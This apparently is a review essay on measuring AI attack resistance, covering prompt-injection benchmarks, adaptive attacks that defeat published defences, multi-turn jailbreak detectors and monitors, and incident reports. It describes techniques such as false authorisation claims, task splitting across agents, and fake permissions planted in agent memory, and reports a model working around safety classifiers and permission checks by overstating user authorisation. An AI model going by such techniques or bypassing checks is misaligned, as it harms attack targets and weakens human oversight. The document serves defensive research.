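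Newer results from the *SEA* benchmark, in which simulated scammers contact a personal assistant, also suggest that resistance to persuasion and resistance to commands are different abilities. When He and colleagues repeated their Chinese-language scams with direct instructions to the agent added to the scammer's messages, the ASR rose from 16.9% to 42.5% for GPT-6 and from 18.1% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The instructions may have made the attack easier for Opus to recognize. Both versions used social engineering, so the test doesn't show how well the instructions would have worked alone.

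The added instructions raised the success rate for eight of the 11 models, but the average loss per scam fell for nine. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose from 84.3% to 86.2%, while the average loss fell from 3,536 yuan to 891. Patient persuasion may be better at getting larger sums. However, a scam also counts as a success if the agent gives away a password, so some attacks may have obtained information instead of money.

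## Tests of defences against attacks they were not built for

A defence that stops one kind of attack may do nothing against another, as happened with the instruction about provenance in Security Arena. Developers usually measure a defence on a fixed list of attacks, most of them written before the defence existed. They can train a model on similar attacks or adjust a filter until it catches the listed ones. The score will then improve even if the defence works only against attacks that resemble those on the list.

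A real attacker can try something that isn't on the list. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind *SEA*, points out that researchers use "adaptive" for two kinds of attacker. One knows how the defence works and plans around it. The other may know nothing about the defence, but keeps trying and learns from the results. A test can include either kind without the other.

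### Twelve defences retested

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations retested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort them into four types:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers, reminders or instructions to the model's input.
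- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used a model trained by reinforcement learning and given the method section of the defence's paper. This model succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. It also succeeded every time against Data Sentinel, whose paper had reported almost no missed attacks.

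The other eight defences protect agents against injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and travel tasks while reading content that may contain an attack. A language model rewrote the injected text after seeing how earlier versions had done, with up to 800 tries per case. MetaSecAlign had reported a success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. These are the results for the other seven:

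| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
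| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of the undefended cases. A developer who added any of these defences to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attack would have seen a perfect score that was not due to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues' headline claim that success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences is about right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no defence had a rate that high on GPT-5 Mini. Their conclusion that the prompting defences made agents no more robust is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce in 80 cases. They expect a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

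PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks. It is unclear how much of that resistance PIGuard would keep if it were adjusted to interfere less.

The search attacker had some advantages that an outsider might lack, such as access to a filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took only 13 to 46 tries, depending on the defence. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time even without details of how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with them.

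More than 500 people also attacked these defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and two others did worse than the search.

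How successes are counted greatly affects how strong a defence appears. In the challenge that used MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models, but people still found 69 injections that worked against MELON.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plans the agent's tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted content. An injection can't change such a plan, so most of the chosen attacks would certainly have failed. But the agent also can't easily change the plan when it finds useful information. In He and colleagues' tests with fixed attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 33% to 1.7%. It also cut the share of user tasks completed during attacks from 44% to 37%.

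### Why more attacks may not make a better defence

One response to these failures is to collect many more attacks and train models to resist them. Developers already do this, using automated tools to find attacks that work on a model. He et al., at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested whether the tool that finds the most attacks also produces the best defence.

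Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. One attack was fixed, and the other two searched for a working injection with about 250 tries per task.

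The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Under the most successful of the three attacks, it carried out the attacker's task in 19 of the 40 cases, compared with 11 for the other copy. He et al. repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the actions it took when no attack was present. The last column gives the results for attacks collected by their own tool, PIPETTE-Red.

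| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two tools had also collected about the same number of attacks, so that comparison is little evidence of the effect of a larger collection. The main evidence against PISmith is therefore the gap between 19 and 11, which could still be chance (p ≈ 0.1 by Fisher's exact test, ignoring that both copies faced the same tasks). The results are better evidence that a much larger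 collection doesn't necessarily help than that it does harm.

The 40 tasks are also unusual because he and colleagues chose ones where simple attacks had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B. This avoids making hundreds of attempts on tasks where an attack has little chance, but 19 of 40 is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed on AgentDojo as a whole. They describe the evaluation as a stress test.

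### Counting attacks and counting techniques

The extra attacks didn't help, probably because many of them were the same attack in different words. Both tools train an attacking model by rewarding it whenever an injection works. Once the model finds a technique that works, it can keep earning the reward by reusing it on every task. A defence trained on the results may learn to resist only a few techniques, even from thousands of examples.

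Both tools try to prevent this, but they measure variety in the wording. RL-Hammer can reward injections for differing from one another in their words or in a numerical representation of the text. PISmith rewards less predictable wording, and relaxes this once the attacks start succeeding. Two injections can have almost no words in common and still use the same technique, especially when they mention different names and accounts. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacking model could earn the reward for variety with superficial changes and irrelevant text.

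He and colleagues therefore tried to measure techniques directly. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An algorithm searches for a small set of basic techniques, D, that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. For a new attack a, another language model rates how fully the techniques in D explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This rating is the explainability score, ES(D, a). A rewording of a familiar attack should score close to 1, and a new technique close to 0.

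They used this score to see how well each collection covered a set of attacks from elsewhere. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its collection should have explained those attacks better as it grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early rounds. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. It gives its attacking model an extra reward of

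success × (1 − ES(D, a)),

where success is 1 or 0. A working attack that the known techniques fully explain earns nothing extra, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. The tool updates D as it goes, so a new technique soon stops being worth repeating.

PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons, which fits the explanation. But its collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so the collections differed in both variety and size. Training on equal numbers of attacks from each tool would separate the two effects. Nobody has checked the explainability scores against human judgements. He and colleagues also say they haven't shown that low variety is the only cause.

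*AutoPI* (2026) also observes that most automated attackers are designed to achieve a high success rate, but not to vary their attacks. It measures coverage against a fixed catalogue of techniques rather than inferring the techniques from the attacks. A fixed catalogue makes tools easier to compare, but it can't include a technique nobody has thought of.

The number of attacks in a vendor's test is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how the attacks differ. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) suggests that anyone told an agent faced thousands of successful attacks should ask how many were really the same attack.

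### How well PIPETTE's own defence held up

The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check whether the content it has just read is meant to redirect it, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. During training, the method scores individual words of the agent's output by whether they are consistent with ignoring the injection or with obeying it. A single pass-or-fail mark for the whole task can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that gave up.

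PIPETTE training cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how three models performed on the 40 chosen tasks against the stronger of the two persistent attackers, which had up to 248 tries per task. The last column gives the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each model completed before and after PIPETTE training.

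| Model | Original model | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (MetaSecAlign) | 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 92.5% (Instruction Hierarchy, built in) | 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

The original gpt-oss-20b appears in the first two columns because OpenAI had already trained it to follow more trusted instructions over less trusted ones, a defence called Instruction Hierarchy.

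Scores on ordinary tasks changed by one task in each case, except that Qwen3-4B completed three more than before, rising from 61.9% to 64.9%. By contrast, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the older tools' attacks gave low hijacking rates but cut its score on ordinary tasks from 40% to about 16%. PIPETTE did reduce task completion during attacks in this test, with Qwen3.6-27B finishing the user's task in 90% of cases, compared with 97.5% before training.

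These large improvements held for tasks and attacks that were not in the training data. But the training tasks came from an extension of AgentDojo that shares some of its tools, and some of the attackers' goals were similar. Another benchmark might be a harder test of generalisation.

The attackers were also fairly weak. They were persistent, but they used a model with only four billion parameters, and He and colleagues gave them no instructions about PIPETTE. A stronger attack might succeed far more often. In the table, attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded in only five of 40 cases, but Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time against a larger version. The models and tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, a rate of 2.5% to 10% against this attacker doesn't rule out a much higher rate against one that is more capable or knows about PIPETTE.

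### Detectors that read the whole conversation

The filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* judge injected content, and many other filters judge one message at a time. Neither kind is well suited to detecting an attack in which each message looks harmless. Judging messages separately also makes false alarms more likely as a conversation gets longer. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations.

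A detector can raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer attacks when it reads the conversation history. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages. With them, false alarms fell from 51.2% to 22.0% of harmless conversations, and missed attacks fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. A false alarm rate of 22.0% is still too high for most products.

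At Zscaler, a security company, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for multi-turn jailbreaks, described in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. It summarises each turn, then looks for patterns across the summaries and can return to particular words. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested *Conf-Guard*, from Layer 6 AI, on automated and human-written attacks. It updates a safety score after every turn and ends the conversation if the score falls too low. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited a monitor that reads the accumulated conversation after each turn. *ASEval* (2026) used general safety classifiers to monitor agents at work.

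| Detector and test | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's detector (Hu and colleagues) | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same test | 21.7% | 5.8% |
| Conf-Guard, automated attacks | 3.4–12.5% | 5% |
| Conf-Guard, human-written attacks | 19.8–47.2% | 5% |
| Monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions* | 87.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3Guard watching agents (*ASEval*) | 82.2–96.7% | 2.7–5.2% |

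The tests used different conversations, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the detectors. They do show how much a detector's performance depends on what it has to find. Hu and colleagues built their own benchmark, which contains many of the same kinds of attack as their training data, although they removed duplicate conversations. The monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions* flagged harmless conversations slightly more often than successful attacks, which is worse than flagging at random.

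A detector can fail when only the source of the attacks changes. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector separating human-written attacks from harmless conversations. But the detector gave successful attacks generated by Crescendo scores similar to those of harmless conversations, or lower. On another model, it did little better than chance. Conf-Guard had the opposite weakness and missed more of the human-written attacks. Neither kind of attack is always harder to detect, so a test needs to include both.

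More context doesn't always help either. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, the conversation history and adjusted it to flag 5% of harmless conversations. In nine of 12 comparisons, it missed more attacks with the history than without it. In one, the share of attacks it missed rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. A classifier designed for single messages may handle the rest of the conversation poorly.

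Classifiers have done especially badly on agents' tasks. *AgentHazard* (2026) divided harmful tasks into steps and showed them to several guard models. None flagged more than 5% of the tasks after reading only the first step, and the best flagged only 27% after reading all the steps. In *ASEval*, some alarms came too late to stop the harmful action.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Conf-Guard offers something the other detectors don't, a guarantee about how many attacks it will stop in time. Let τ be the last turn the user sees before the detector ends the conversation, and τ* the last turn before the model's first harmful reply. The detector has acted in time if τ ≤ τ*. The developer chooses a target γ, such as 95%, and the method guarantees that

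P(τ ≤ τ*) ≥ γ.

To achieve this, the developer sets the threshold using known attacks. With 99 known attacks and a target of 95%, for example, the detector has to stop at least 95 of them in time. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

The guarantee also requires the new attacks to be exchangeable with the known ones, roughly as if they were all random draws from the same pool. The attacker may adapt during a conversation, but a technique missing from the pool can break this assumption. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold with some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. It therefore applies to more attacks of the same kind, and an attacker who studies the detector has good reason to try a different kind.

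### False alarms and informed attackers

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, Zscaler's detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every attack it caught, at the error rates in the table. That might be tolerable if an alarm only prompted a further check, but Conf-Guard ends the conversation, which could leave an agent's work half finished.

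Most of these studies count the harmless conversations that the detector flagged and don't measure how much work the agent completed. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) looked at completed work and found that guards that mainly block actions often stopped the user's legitimate task along with the attack. The paper's own system can instead tell the agent what is wrong with its plan and let it try again.

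A capable general model might make fewer mistakes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini separated attacks from harmless sessions perfectly when it read full transcripts, but rules out routine use because of the cost, delay and loss of privacy. The paper's small benchmark may also have been easy, since Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, missed more than a fifth of the attacks in Zscaler's test.

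None of these studies reports results against an attacker who knew about the conversation-level detector and could adapt to it. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. The attackers in *Conf-Guard* responded to the chat model, not to the detector. *Stateful Guardrails* came somewhat closer by disguising its attacks in three ways and rescoring them, but it chose the disguises in advance. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), citing earlier work, says that even filters that follow a whole session are substantially vulnerable, particularly to adaptive attacks such as X-Teaming. An attacker may not need inside knowledge to start adapting, because a detector that ends the conversation reveals which message triggered it.

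## What reports from deployed systems show

Real attackers also use framing and task splitting, often more crudely than researchers do in tests. The evidence comes from chat logs that security researchers recovered from attackers and from AI developers' reports of misuse on their own services.

### Logs that attackers left behind

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026) analyses the prompts of people who used AI for hacking, fraud and finding software flaws. Talos is the threat intelligence group of Cisco, the company behind the paired tests of 15 models. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor record prompts on the computer where they run. The attackers exposed these records online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explains in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

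Talos gives no total for the logs or the people behind them. Its report has ten case headings, but two of those cases show little about safeguards, because no conversation survived in one and the surviving conversations in the other had no clear connection to the crime. The rest vary widely in size. One consists of five sessions, another of 64, and a third of two long sessions in which the agent took more than 4,200 actions.

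The methods Talos found were simple, with no elaborate encoding or disguise. Users often just claimed to own the system they were targeting, and the model accepted the claim without proof. Others called the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split risky work across several sessions and files.

One fraud operator wrote a false authorisation into the agent's long-term memory, so that every later session began with it. A test that starts each session with an empty memory would miss this kind of framing. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided intrusions among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles and described the tasks in neutral words. No agent had the whole objective, and Talos found almost no sign that the models resisted. *Hidden in Plain Sight* similarly found that agents refused divided tasks far less often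 than whole ones.

The models did refuse in several of the other cases:

| Use | What the user claimed | How the model responded |
|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to overload websites | Testing protection for a home network | Built the basic tool, then objected repeatedly |
| Mass emailing | The recipients were the user's own former customers | Objected, then withdrew its objection |
| Attacking apps that handle cryptocurrency | The agent was a hacker by profession | Refused, so the user switched to an uncensored model |
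| Hunting for flaws to report | The work was for a bug bounty | Often asked for proof, but sometimes gave way when the user repeated the claim |
| Testing websites for weaknesses | "It's my own site" | Refused some attacks and carried out others |

Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection". The cases support a slightly different conclusion, that models refused fairly often but a refusal rarely ended the project. In the first case, the model objected after the user already had a working tool. In the second, the model called the emails "phishing-adjacent" but reversed its position after one unverified claim. It even gave an explanation the user hadn't offered for some suspicious file names.

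The refusals still had some effect. The user with the website tool had to keep arguing to get further help, and the other user spent a lot of time trying to persuade the original model before switching. But a low attack success rate for a commercial model doesn't measure what happens after an attacker moves to a model without safeguards.

Honest people make the same claims. One user in the logs was apparently a legitimate researcher working within the written rules of a real bug bounty, and the model helped without objecting. Talos admits it is hard to tell whether some of the others had a client's permission or invented the story to get past the safeguards. Analysts can't settle this even after reading the whole session, so a model is unlikely to be able to from a single message. Biasini told Axios that models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

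These cases may not be typical of attackers. The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and attackers who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find. In *APort Vault*, false claims of authority almost never worked. Such claims may work better in security testing, where many legitimate users make them, but the logs may also overrepresent people who had found a method that worked. Cisco has a commercial interest in the result, as it does with its paired tests.

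### A thousand sessions from one attacker

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* comes closer to providing a count. An attacker had copied Claude Code and Codex onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered this, downloaded the attacker's working directory and gave it to the researchers, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The files included full session logs and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

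The attacker presented all his requests as part of an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine policy violations (records that a request had broken the developer's rules) and GPT-5.2-Codex produced one. After a violation, the attacker reworded the request in milder terms and emphasised the supposed authorisation more.

That is fewer than one violation per 100 sessions, but it doesn't mean that attacks succeeded 99% of the time, because some sessions may have contained nothing that a model should refuse and others many harmful requests. A model could also have declined in its reply without triggering a recorded violation. The number of sessions is also uncertain. The attacker had stolen his copy of Claude from a software developer, whose innocent sessions were among the files, and OALABS gives the same round figure for the attacker's sessions as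 for all the sessions in the files.

Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the best results in Cisco's paired tests, yet one attacker used it in a long series of breaches. These findings are compatible because Cisco tested a broad set of harmful requests, while the attacker needed only one kind of help, had a cover story that suited it, and could try again whenever a request failed. Anyone who used Cisco's rates to predict how the model would respond to him would have been badly wrong.

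### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case reported by a developer is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

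The attackers combined a false role with task splitting. They said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive tests. (In a shorter account with the same title, Anthropic says instead that they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm.) Their software then broke each operation into small technical tasks and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the software kept track of the overall plan, so each agent could do its work without being told the purpose.

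People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery.

Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Splitting a task can hide the purpose of each request, but it doesn't hide the volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the framing worked unnoticed.

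Outsiders complained that they could check little of this. Security reports normally include technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that help other organisations find the same attacker. Anthropic published none, which several specialists criticised in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released such models, so both sides had a commercial interest.

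Anthropic also corrected its shorter account a day after publishing it. The original gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but the correct description was thousands of requests, often several per second.

These objections mainly concern the campaign's scale, who was behind it and how much Claude did alone. They cast less doubt on the account of how the attackers persuaded the model, because the Talos and OALABS logs show other people succeeding with the same two methods. However, the logs are not evidence that this campaign happened as described.

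Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that the campaign's method has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says that they aren't typical, so these cases can show that the method has spread but not how common it has become.

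### What developers publish about new models

Developers test new models before release and summarise the results in documents often called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. In multi-turn tests of harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat product improved results in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

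The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. The attackers in the Talos and OALABS logs relied on this weakness. The finding comes from an automated behavioural audit, separate from the multi-turn tests, so a reader who looked only at the multi-turn result could miss it.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June 2026, has overall multi-turn performance similar to that of Sonnet 4.6 but tends to raise concerns about the user's aim earlier, for example by asking what something is for before making it. That could matter a great deal for an agent. In the Talos case about overloading websites, the model objected only once the tool existed. If any refusal in the conversation counted as a success for the defender, early and late objections would score the same.

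In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI similarly describes the model, also from September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's study of automated injection attacks on Gemini covers only instructions hidden in content, so it provides little evidence about how Gemini handles a malicious user who builds up a false context over several turns.

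Most of these statements compare a model with an earlier one and give no attack success rate. A buyer can learn from them that a model has improved, but not whether attacks on it now succeed one time in ten or one time in 1,000. The statements also go out of date quickly. Anthropic upgraded Fable and Mythos again on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A published rate can be just as hard to interpret if the counting rule is unclear. In its review of the system card for Claude Fable 5, the company Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injection attacks on the model when it works as a coding agent, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.

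That description fits two counting rules. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model resisted a persistent attacker almost every time. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, the rate for a persistent attacker could be much higher:

| Model | Quoted rate | Highest possible any-of-200 rate, if the quoted rate is per attempt |
|---|---|---|
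| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | 98.5% |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent and that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. The figures would be lower if some scenarios were more vulnerable than others. Fable 5 looks better than Opus 4.8 under either rule, but only one rule would justify letting Fable 5 work on untrusted code without other protection. Publishing the attack success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 200 attempts would remove the ambiguity, but Ulurmak and Kurban found that few leading models have such figures.

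### The missing denominator

To calculate an attack success rate, one needs both the successes and the attempts. Reports of real incidents supply some of the successes and almost none of the attempts. Suppose attackers make N attempts, a share p of them succeed, and someone detects and reports a share d of the successes. The expected number of reported successes is then

R = N × p × d.

The number of reported successes isn't enough to determine how often attacks succeed or how many have succeeded. Twenty reports could come from 40 attempts with a 50% success rate, if every success was detected. They could also come from 20,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, if one success in ten was detected. The success rate is 50 times as high in the first case, but the second case has ten times as many successful attacks.

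Some incident reports contain a denominator, but usually for something other than how often the model complied. The espionage campaign had about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. That ratio measures how often the attackers got into a network, and an intrusion could fail because the target had good security even if Claude had done everything the attackers asked. One attacker in the Cisco Talos report had a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. That figure depends mostly on how many of the hosts had a particular flaw.

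It isn't clear what should count as an attempt. An attacker who splits a job across 50 sessions has made one attempt at the job but 50 at getting the model to cooperate. Most of those sessions would look like ordinary work, so a developer would miss them unless it connected them. Developers also can't see what attackers do elsewhere. Anthropic notes that it could see only how Claude was used, and an uncensored model on an attacker's own computer may leave no record with any developer.

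An absence of incidents also doesn't show that a model is safe. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but the system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026, so attackers could have used that model for only the last part of the period the report covers. Some attackers may also have preferred cheaper models or escaped detection.

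Anthropic publishes one figure from real use with a clear denominator. It reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored during internal use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A completion is one output from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds, so the share of sessions affected could be much higher. The figure also covers only the cases that monitoring caught, and those cases involved a model trying to finish its user's task, not an attacker trying to misuse the model.

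None of these reports links a benchmark score to a rate of harm in use. Researchers would need both figures for several models, and they would have to account for attackers choosing which model to use. A model that refuses more often may drive attackers to its competitors, so it would have a good benchmark score and few incidents while total harm stayed the same. A more capable model may attract more attackers even if it refuses more often than its rivals, which would make a good score appear to go with more harm.

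Deployed systems also keep changing. A benchmark usually tests a model at one point in time, often without the filters and account monitoring used in deployment. Anthropic banned accounts and improved its detection after the espionage campaign, so the later incident rate for the same model would partly reflect those changes.

A developer could better estimate how often users make framed harmful requests, and how often the agent complies, by having people review a random sample of agent sessions, including ones that no filter had flagged. The sample would have to be very large if such requests are rare. Like Talos, the reviewers would often be unable to tell from a session log whether the user really had permission.
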